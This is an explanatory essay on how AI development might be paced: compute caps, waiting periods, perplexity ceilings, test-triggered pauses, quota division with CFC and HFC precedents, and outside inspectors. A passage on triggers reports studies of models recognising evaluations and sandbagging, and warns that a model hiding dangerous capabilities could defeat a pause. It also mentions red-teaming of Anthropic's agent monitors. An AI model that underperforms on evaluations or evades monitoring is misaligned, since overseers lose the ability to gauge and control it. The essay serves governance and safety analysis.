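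Developers under a limit on pretraining could still make a lot of progress by other means. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that, by OpenAI's measurements, pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before answering. A ban on new pretraining might therefore have slowed OpenAI only a little in those years. It would probably slow the company more now, since the same measurements show pretraining improving quickly again in 2026.

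A late start also sets a developer back by less than the length of the delay, because its compute keeps growing while it waits. If that compute grows fourfold a year, the developer has about 17 percent more after six weeks and can use all of it when the training run begins.

### Why a fixed compute cap loosens each year

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. If a new training method needs a third as much, one chip can do what used to take three. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency since some starting date.

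Suppose a developer's physical compute grows fivefold each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute then becomes 5 × 3 = 15 times as large each year. Under a flat cap, physical compute stops growing, but effective compute still triples each year. To limit that growth to a doubling, the cap must fall by a third every year, because 2/3 × 3 = 2. The table repeats the calculation for algorithms that become six times as efficient each year.

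| | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute, no cap | 15 times | 30 times |
| With a flat cap | 3 times | 6 times |
| Yearly cut in the cap that holds growth to twofold | One third | Two thirds |
| That cap after three years, as a share of the first | 30 percent | 4 percent |

Suppose a regulator expects efficiency to triple each year and cuts the cap by a third annually, so that effective compute doubles each year. If efficiency actually grows sixfold, effective compute will quadruple each year instead.

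The inputs are uncertain. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year, close to the recent growth in Anthropic's total spending. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

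Efficiency may be growing faster now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding covers models as a whole, so it gives no direct figure for algorithms. But if algorithms alone improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, because two years' progress would happen in one.

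However, a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that when compute is harder to get, so are the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past gain came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, so developers held to smaller runs would gain less from changes whose benefits grow with scale. A flat cap is therefore likely to hold back effective compute more than the example implies, at least if it covers experiments as well as the largest runs, though nobody has tested how much more.

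### Waiting periods

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period begins when training ends. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the waiting period is a trial and covers models that exceed the previous highest level of performance. During the 14 days, the company may still use such a model for safety and security research if it has found internal use safe. The delay gives human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build another.

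Amodei presents this and Anthropic's other measures as first steps towards the law he proposes. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones. The responsible agency could extend the wait considerably, and safety work would have narrow exceptions, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

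The comparison is good in one respect, because a wait has more effect when AI research is faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes no progress during the wait and needs 120 days to build a new model once it can use the last one. The next table shows the time from one model to the next, both in this case and if AI help cuts the building time to 30 days.

| Length of the wait | Building takes 120 days | Building takes 30 days |
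|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 134 days | 44 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 120 days |

A 14-day wait reduces the number of models per year by only about a tenth at the slower pace, but by about a third at the faster pace. A 90-day wait at the faster pace cancels the whole speed-up. However fast research becomes, a developer with a 90-day wait can't complete more than about four such generations a year.

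In practice the developer's staff would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. The wait also limits how often a developer can use a better model but not how much better each one is, so a developer that expects to wait three months has a reason to make each new model a bigger improvement.

How well the rule works would depend on how it defines the end of training and which models are capable enough to count. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a nearly finished copy may be almost as useful for research as the final version. The waiting period should therefore start only when the developer stops changing the model, and the ban should cover earlier copies too. A developer could also avoid waiting entirely by releasing ten small upgrades that each fall below the capability threshold, so the agency would need to compare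 each upgrade with the last model that went through a full waiting period.

The safety exception is harder to define. Research into why a model takes shortcuts in its training tasks could make it both safer and better at those tasks. A narrow exception would block some useful safety work, while a broad one would let developers continue much of their capability research by calling it safety research.

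### Capability conditions and OpenAI's rising ceiling

Under Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, the law could either limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable or forbid them to train or deploy a model above a certain capability without matching safeguards. UA.News reported that he prefers the second option and would let the agency set the thresholds. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* also describes the principle as giving regulators the power to block such models.

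A limit on capabilities avoids the need to keep lowering a compute cap, because it applies to what a model can do, regardless of how the developer built it. It also rewards safety work, since a developer with better safeguards may build more capable models. But a regulator can check a run's compute before training begins, whereas it can test capabilities only once a model exists. To stop a dangerous model before training, the regulator would have to forecast the model's capabilities.

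OpenAI's proposal of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, also bases its limit on capability. Altman and Brockman propose a ceiling on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The conditions for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

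Pachocki had given some of those details eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to commit to a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers.

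#### What perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, a developer runs the model on text excluded from its training data and records the probability p it gave each actual next token. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always splits its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

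Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set, which is its own internal code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the usual choice, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 percent, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He did not propose this or any other range as the first limit, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no date.

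Perplexity has two advantages over compute as a basis for a limit. It reflects gains in pretraining efficiency, which a compute cap misses. Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, called it much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also predict perplexity before training. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final score on its internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so a regulator could in principle refuse a run before it starts. However, the regulator could not tell from the forecast what capabilities the model would have at that score.

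#### Comparing scores between developers

A model's loss per token depends partly on how its developer divides text into tokens. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. The second model then looks far more advanced even though it predicts no better. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead.

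Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model that has seen a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no more capable in general. According to HeadTopics, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But PYMNTS reported that Microsoft's AI chief says the developers' scores are not directly comparable. A common test set doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since OpenAI's models may be more familiar with the way OpenAI writes code.

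A ceiling would also give developers close to it a reason to score badly, whereas they now want to score well. They could lower their scores by leaving out training data that resembles the test. An outside body would have to test models on many kinds of new, secret text so that developers couldn't prepare to raise or lower their scores.

Even a perfectly comparable score would miss much of the progress. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing perplexity. Equal improvements in the score also don't mean equal gains in capability. Text is always partly unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible score, though nobody knows what it is. Near that score, a small improvement may bring a large gain in intelligence.

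Perplexity also doesn't show how a model's abilities compare with people's. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people predicted the next token worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, models passed people years before they could do most human jobs. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and a ceiling defined relative to people would have to rely mostly on those other evaluations.

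### Dates and triggers

A pause can start on a fixed date or when some event triggers it. A date is easier to check, but it gives members a reason to hurry beforehand. When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the United States proposed scrapping battleships still under construction. Japan had commissioned the *Mutsu* less than three weeks earlier and insisted that it was complete, while British and American officials said it was not. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States finished two battleships it would have scrapped and Britain built two new ones.

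If a pause on pretraining lets current runs finish, developers will start as many as they can before it begins. A rule that stops every run when the pause begins removes this incentive. Developers would not lose the work already done, because they can save the state of a run and resume it later, although their machines may stand idle in the meantime.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme with a trigger based on tests. The four legal forms that Felstead compares also come from this paper.

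1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

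Felstead sees the main benefit as time to investigate and reduce the danger. A developer also has less to lose by reporting a failure under the scheme, because the others have to stop too. Since they all stop together, they stay in roughly the same order. Under a common ceiling, the leader waits at the limit while the others catch up. Leaders may therefore prefer a pause triggered by tests, while followers may prefer a ceiling.

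The scheme can stop every developer over a harmless model, or miss a dangerous one. If five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent a year. If a test misses a dangerous capability 20 percent of the time, and all five developers reach that capability at about the same time, the chance that every test misses it is about 1 in 3,000 when the tests are independent. If they all use the same test with the same blind spot, the chance may be close to 1 in 5. A common standard makes results easier to compare, but loses much of the protection that independent tests provide. These error rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones for the most serious dangers.

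Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. *AI Sandbagging* (2024), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, showed that models could do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. The researchers had instructed or trained the models to do this, so the study doesn't show that models hide abilities on their own. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of testing.

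This weakness is serious in a test that triggers a pause, because developers may continue if their model passes. A model that hides a dangerous capability would therefore keep the whole industry working when it most needs to stop. Evaluators can make hiding harder by training the model to do well on the dangerous task, but they need deep access to the model and a good idea of what to look for.

A second trigger that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation would help. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months. Developers could agree to stop for a joint review at similar intervals, whatever the earlier tests had found. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a fourfold rise takes about six months. Developers would stop more often than the known dangers require, but they would no longer rely on one set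 of tests to detect every danger in time.

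## Setting baselines and dividing the quota

Once the members have agreed what to limit and set a total, they have to divide that total among themselves. Most schemes give each firm a percentage of its baseline, so firms bargain hard over how the baseline is calculated. It can be based on past output or on assessed capacity, which is the most a firm could produce with everything running. Past output is easier to check, because invoices and power bills record it, but using it penalises a firm that had a bad year or had just begun to expand. That firm does better under a capacity baseline, but somebody must then decide how much a half-built plant counts for, and OPEC's members have argued over such judgments for decades.

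### Why firms inflate their baselines

As an illustration, suppose five developers, A to E, use 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 units of R&D compute, and the total must fall from 100 to 60. They announce that they will divide the 60 units in proportion to what each uses next quarter. If none of them changes its use, C will get 12 units. If C alone raises its use to 25, it will get 25/105 of the 60 units, or 14.3, for as long as the agreement lasts. If all five raise their use by 25%, their quotas will stay the same and the extra spending will gain them nothing.

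The result is worse if the agreement requires each developer to cut 40 percent from its baseline instead of fixing the total. The inflated baselines add up to 125 units, so the developers may use 75, a real cut of 25 percent.

A developer can inflate its baseline at little cost by running low-value experiments on idle machines or recording customer service as research. Once the limit applies, it has an incentive to record research as customer service instead.

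The usual remedy is to choose a period that has already ended. For AI, the first half of 2026 is a reasonable candidate, because the public argument about pacing began in July and Anthropic's prospectus already gives its compute spending for those months. But old baselines are unfair to fast-growing firms. Suppose two developers used equal compute a year ago, and since then one's use has grown fourfold and the other's threefold, roughly the recent growth in spending at Anthropic and OpenAI. If they must now cut their combined use by 40 percent and the old baseline gives them equal quotas, the first loses 48 percent of its present compute and the second 30 percent.

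Updating the baseline every year would fix this, but firms would again have an incentive to inflate it. Annual updates would also penalize restraint, since a firm that used less than its quota would get a smaller one next time.

### How the United States divided CFC production

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, and to halve them by 1998. Because 1986 was already over, no maker could raise its baseline by producing more. The US Environmental Protection Agency still lacked firms' 1986 figures, and its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) gave them 30 days to report their production, imports and exports for that year.

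In August 1988 the agency turned the national limit into allowances for each firm. The five American companies that made CFCs and related chemicals called halons received all the production allowances, in proportion to their 1986 output. The agency weighted each kilogram by the damage it does to ozone, so a firm could change its mix of CFCs as long as the total damage stayed within its limit.

A producer needed two allowances for each weighted kilogram, one for production and one for consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. An importer needed only a consumption allowance. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) gives the example of a producer with production allowances for 20 kilograms and consumption allowances for 15. It can make 15 kilograms, and if it proves it has exported 5 of them, it can make 5 more. Allowances expired at the end of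 each control period. Firms could sell them, but under the 1992 rule the seller gave up an extra 1 percent of the amount sold, so every trade slightly lowered the national total.

The fixed baseline made it easy to tighten the limit. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and Congress wrote yearly steps into the Clean Air Act that lowered the limit from 85 percent of the baseline in 1991 to 50 percent in 1995 and 15 percent in 1997. Governments later moved the deadline for ending production up to January 1996. At each step EPA could multiply the same baselines by a smaller percentage without renegotiating the shares.

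#### The windfall and the tax

A limit on output raises the price, and firms that receive their allowances free keep the difference. EPA officials estimated that CFC makers could gain $7.2 billion in added profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Economists at the Federal Trade Commission recommended auctioning the allowances in *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988). They accepted that a windfall does no immediate harm to efficiency, because it only moves money from the government to the firms. But they worried that firms would spend heavily on lobbying for larger shares, in some circumstances as much as the shares were worth. They also suggested that the EPA keep the power to reassign the allowances of any producer that hoarded them to push up prices.

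Congress chose a tax instead. From 1990, makers and importers paid $1.37 a pound, multiplied by a factor for the damage each chemical does to ozone. The tax was about twice the price of the product, according to New Rules Project's *US domestic phaseout of CFC's*. ILSR, an American research group, reported that it raised $360 million in its first year.

Suppose a pound of CFC costs $0.70 to make and the quota pushes its price up to $1.70. A tax of up to $1 then comes out of the makers' $1 windfall, because buyers will still pay $1.70 for the limited supply. A tax of $1.37 takes the whole windfall and raises the price to $2.07, so sales fall below the quota. The real tax may have had this effect. Hoerner credits it with helping to cut production well beyond what the treaty required, though makers were also introducing substitutes at the time.

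### The present system for HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses. They do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires an 85 percent cut by 2036. Under EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons*, firms again need transferable production and consumption allowances. The national limit is 60 percent of the baseline through 2028 and drops to 30 percent in 2029.

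For the first HFC allowances, EPA instead averaged each company's best three years between 2011 and 2019. One bad year therefore didn't lower a firm's average, and a burst of output in a single year raised it by only a third of the increase. Because companies peaked at different times, their averages added up to more than the market had ever used in one year, and EPA scaled them all down. It also set aside a small reserve, partly for new importers, whereas a newcomer to the CFC market had to buy allowances from an existing firm. Sellers of HFC allowances give up an extra 5 percent, compared with 1 percent under the 1992 rule.

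Between these two programmes, EPA ran a similar one for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), another group of refrigerants. Its 2009 rule disregarded some earlier trades that the buyers believed had permanently raised their baselines. In 2010 a court struck down the company baselines for two of the chemicals. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2013) recounts that the agency did not publish replacement allowances for 2011 until August of that year. An agreement on compute should therefore state in advance whether a sale transfers one year's quota or the baseline itself, because a dispute of that length could outlast a short pause.

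### Dividing 60 units among five developers

The five developers could divide their 60 units in proportion to past use, equally, or by auction. The auction example assumes that they value extra compute differently and that, at $1 billion a unit, they want to buy 21, 10, 15, 9 and 5 units, a total of 60. The last two columns show how many units each developer would trade at that price if it had received its quota free.

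| Developer | Use now | Proportional share | Equal share | Bought at auction | Trade after proportional shares | Trade after equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 21 | 12 | 21 | None | Buys 9 |
| B | 25 | 15 | 12 | 10 | Sells 5 | Sells 2 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 12 | 15 | Buys 3 | Buys 3 |
| D | 12 | 7.2 | 12 | 9 | Buys 1.8 | Sells 3 |
| E | 8 | 4.8 | 12 | 5 | Buys 0.2 | Sells 7 |

Proportional shares cut every firm's production by 40 percent. Equal shares cut A by about two thirds and D not at all, while E gets 4 units more than it uses. At the auction price, A's free quota is worth $9 billion more under proportional shares than under equal ones, and B's is worth $3 billion more. Equal shares are worth $4.8 billion more to D and $7.2 billion more to E, and C's quota is the same under both. In the auction, all five firms pay for their quota, and the government collects $60 billion.

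If developers can trade quota, each ends up using the same amount whichever method is used to divide it, and the method determines only who pays whom. Trading can also raise total use. Under equal shares without trading, E at first leaves 4 of its units unused, so the five developers use only 56 of the 60 units. If E can sell those 4 units, the five use all 60.

This is harmless for CFCs, because only the total affects the ozone layer. In AI, much of the danger may come from the most advanced model. If A bought 14 units on top of its proportional share, it would be back at 35 and wouldn't have slowed down at all, even though the industry had cut its compute by 40 percent. A might pay well above $1 billion a unit for this, since each unit it buys also holds back a rival. An agreement meant to slow the frontier would therefore need to cap how much quota any one developer can hold. It should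 also make quotas expire, as CFC allowances did, so that a developer couldn't save up two years' worth for one enormous training run.

Developers also rent computing hardware from each other. Anthropic rents the whole output of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, from its rival xAI. Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026) describes a startup, Ornn, that is building a marketplace for computing power. The quota therefore has to count compute against the developer that uses it. If it counted compute against the owner, a developer could exceed its limit by renting more.

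### Proposals for compute permits

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan includes cap-and-trade, in which a government limits the total and firms trade permits within that limit. Under the main terms quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the countries in the agreement would let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, governments would auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. The payment would reach $45,000 a person in 2032.

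These permits limit growth and share out its gains. They would not produce a cut like the one in the five-developer example, because the fourfold annual growth they allow is about as fast as Anthropic's compute spending is growing now. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the growing stock of chips would make a secret project far more dangerous if the agreement broke down. The LessWrong review predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate, because no baseline suits both the United States and China. The United States would reject a baseline of existing robot numbers because China has more robots, and a per-person limit would shrink China's lead.

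Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also supports a simpler domestic rule. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with him, give the example of requiring developers to spend 80 percent of their compute on customers and 20 percent on R&D. Anthropic now spends roughly 66 percent of its compute on R&D, so the rule would at first cut its R&D compute by about 70 percent. Like any limit on the research share, the rule would allow more R&D compute as total compute grew.

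*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, January 2026) proposes a cap with different aims, reducing energy use and helping smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference for customers and exempt training, because they fear that limiting all computation would harm research. Allowances would be free, so that companies don't move abroad to avoid paying for them. They reject equal shares, which would force a company like OpenAI to turn users away. Each company would instead receive A = O × B × C, where O is the computation it performs, B is a benchmark for energy per operation, and C is an adjustment factor. An efficient company would have allowances left over to sell.

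Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses less computation when it must give up an allowance for each operation. In their simplest case, an allowance price equal to the ordinary cost of computing cuts use by about 29 percent. The proof assumes a fixed number of allowances, but under their formula a company that doubles its computation eventually gets twice as many. The scheme therefore rewards efficiency without firmly capping total computation, and it gives companies a reason to inflate O.

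The scheme could even speed up frontier development. It raises the cost of serving customers but not of training, so a developer might move machines from customers to research. The AI Futures Project's inference-only pause would move them from research to customers.

Compute permits can also be used mainly to redistribute income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) lists them alongside taxes and a universal basic income. A government that depends on permit revenue has a reason to sell more permits, which conflicts with using them to slow development.

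### Contracts already signed

Developers reserve chips and data centres years ahead, and must usually pay for that capacity whether or not they are allowed to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic to Pay xAI $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute Capacity*. Suppliers have commitments too, and SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* put Microsoft's new binding commitments at about $300 billion.

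A cut in R&D compute would probably cost developers much less than these sums suggest, because they could use the freed machines to serve customers. If R&D takes 66 percent of a developer's compute, cutting it by 40 percent frees about 26 percent of the total. On the Colossus 1 contract alone, that capacity is worth about $330 million a month. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, so giving them the freed capacity would roughly double what they get. They might not buy that much more at current prices, especially if every developer offered its spare capacity at once.

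The loss grows with the amount of capacity still to be delivered, because even a flat cap bars a developer from using the growth in R&D compute it has already contracted for. Developers could prepare by negotiating new contracts that let them resell or postpone capacity. If a regulator gives larger quotas to developers with large commitments, developers will sign more contracts to raise their quotas, unless the regulator counts only those signed before a past date.

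### Whether past use protects the leaders

Under proportional shares, developer A keeps 35 percent of the total for as long as the agreement lasts, however good its rivals become. A sixth developer gets nothing unless another developer sells it some quota. CFC makers had similar protection, but a right to compute is worth more because the market for it is growing, while theirs was about to disappear.

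Still, a voluntary agreement needs A's consent, and A has little reason to accept a cut of two thirds while D doesn't cut at all. A compromise would divide half the total proportionally and half equally, giving the five firms 16.5, 13.5, 12, 9.6 and 8.4 units. Congress wouldn't need A's consent to pass a law, so it would have less reason to give quotas away for free.

An auction removes the leaders' windfall without necessarily reducing their lead. In the example, A gets 21 units from the auction, its proportional share, but pays $21 billion for them. Newcomers can bid on the same terms, though few could raise that much money. A reserve like the one for HFC importers would help them more. Setting aside 5 percent of the 60 units would give newcomers 3 units and leave A with only about one fewer.

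## Auditors and inspectors inside the firm

A developer that accepts a quota will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to theirs, but most of the evidence is inside the rivals' offices and data centres. The developers can report their own figures or admit inspectors. Cartels, whaling nations and bank regulators have tried both, and who employed the inspectors often mattered more than how much the inspectors could see.

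### How two cartels checked their members

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to pig and chicken feed. From 1992 to 1995 five producers, led by the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) and Japan's Ajinomoto, fixed its price and later each producer's share of sales. An ADM executive, Mark Whitacre, helped the FBI record many of their meetings, so the court record is unusually detailed.

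Each producer reported its monthly sales to Ajinomoto, which compared them with the agreed shares. A producer that finished the year above its share was supposed to buy the excess from those that had fallen short. Suppose two producers are each allowed to sell 20,000 tonnes, and one sells 23,000 while the other sells 17,000. The first then buys 3,000 tonnes from the second, and both end up with roughly the revenue they would have had at 20,000. An accidental overrun therefore does little damage and doesn't have to lead to a price war. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with this kind of compensation scheme were less likely to collapse on their own.

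But the scheme also gave a producer that had sold too much a reason to hide sales, because it had to buy one tonne less for each tonne it hid. Ajinomoto doubted ADM's claims about its new plant in Illinois, so ADM let Ajinomoto's people tour it. A tour can show a plant's capacity, but not how much the company sells.

From 1993, AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, worked for a cartel of companies that made organic peroxides, which are chemicals used in plastics. It collected and audited their sales figures and calculated how far each company was from its agreed share. It kept the cartel's written agreement in its safe, and reimbursed members for travel to meetings so that the trips would not appear in their accounts. It also worked for two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives that protect plastics during processing, and mediated disputes within them.

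The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand a token €1,000 over the peroxides cartel in 2003, and €348,000 over the stabilisers cartel in 2009. AC-Treuhand argued that it could not have restricted competition in chemicals because it didn't sell any. An Advocate General, who advises the EU Court of Justice, agreed, but in October 2015 the Court ruled that a firm that knowingly and actively helps run a cartel is liable even if it works in another market.

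AC-Treuhand had an advantage as a monitor because it worked for all the members, and each of them wanted accurate figures about the others. An auditor for a lawful AI pause could likewise work for all the developers. It would have to tell them much less, because antitrust law restricts which figures competitors may exchange, but for most purposes they need to know only whether each developer is within its limit.

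### Inspectors on the Soviet whaling fleets

Under the whaling convention of 1946, governments set catch limits, protected some species and banned the killing of undersized whales. Every factory ship, which processed whales at sea, had to carry at least two inspectors so that one could always be on duty. The government whose flag the ship flew appointed and paid them. The Soviet state also owned its fleet and set production targets, and crews earned bonuses for exceeding them.

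*Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), by Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham, uses Soviet industry records to estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and left nearly 180,000 of them out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission. In the Southern Hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported about 2,700 humpbacks and killed more than 48,000. Inspectors had nearly perfect access, since they stood on the deck where crews cut up the whales. The false reporting lasted because the inspectors answered to the state that was submitting the figures. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had ended, the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov disclosed the falsification, and former fleet scientists produced records they had kept.

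Norway had proposed international observers in the 1950s, but the whaling countries argued over the details until 1972. Unreported Soviet catches then fell sharply, but by then few humpback or blue whales were left in the Antarctic to protect. The scheme was also modest. Whaling countries exchanged observers, so Soviet and Japanese observers watched each other's fleets.

Ivashchenko and Clapham later used the true Soviet records to check Japan's. In *What's the Catch?* (2015), they compared the female sperm whales that the two countries had caught in the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969. Japanese fleets reported that 97 percent of theirs met the minimum legal length, while fewer than 7 percent did in the true Soviet records. Ivashchenko and Clapham concluded that the Japanese lengths were false, even though Japan's ships also carried inspectors. Nobody could make this comparison at the time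 because the Soviet figures available to other countries were also false.

### Resident bank examiners

Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, the federal supervisors who work inside large banks and have broad access to data, processes and staff. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps resident teams at the largest national banks, and the Federal Reserve has its own teams. Examiners can demand any record, and obstructing them is a crime. They rate the bank's condition, and their agency can order the bank to correct a problem. Their findings normally stay confidential.

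The bank pays the OCC for its supervision, but under a published formula, so it cannot reward an individual examiner for leniency. It can sometimes seek leniency by changing regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a smaller agency that depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

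Even a large resident team can miss a serious problem. The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to the OCC. It also found that the examiners had failed to follow up on warnings they did receive, including repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

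Researchers have done several studies of whether examiners grow too close to the banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He reported that its staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. Beim relied on interviews, so his report shows that the problem existed but not how often it changed a decision.

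*Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) used a better measure of leniency. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so both see the same banks and neither chooses when. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The difference seemed to come mostly from state regulators' concern for the local economy, and the study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at the bank. An evaluator who believes in an AI developer's mission could be lenient for a similar reason, without any promise of reward.

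Supervision still appears to be worth having. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisors' time. The banks that received more held safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's work with developers used to be much less formal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier METR statement that it had only piloted informal tests with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had received non-public access and free computing credits from developers. METR said then that it wanted formal arrangements. By March 2026, one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

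Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

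Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. An evaluator in the lowest tier conducts a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator in the middle tier sees more, can publish without approval, and has the same right to challenge redactions.

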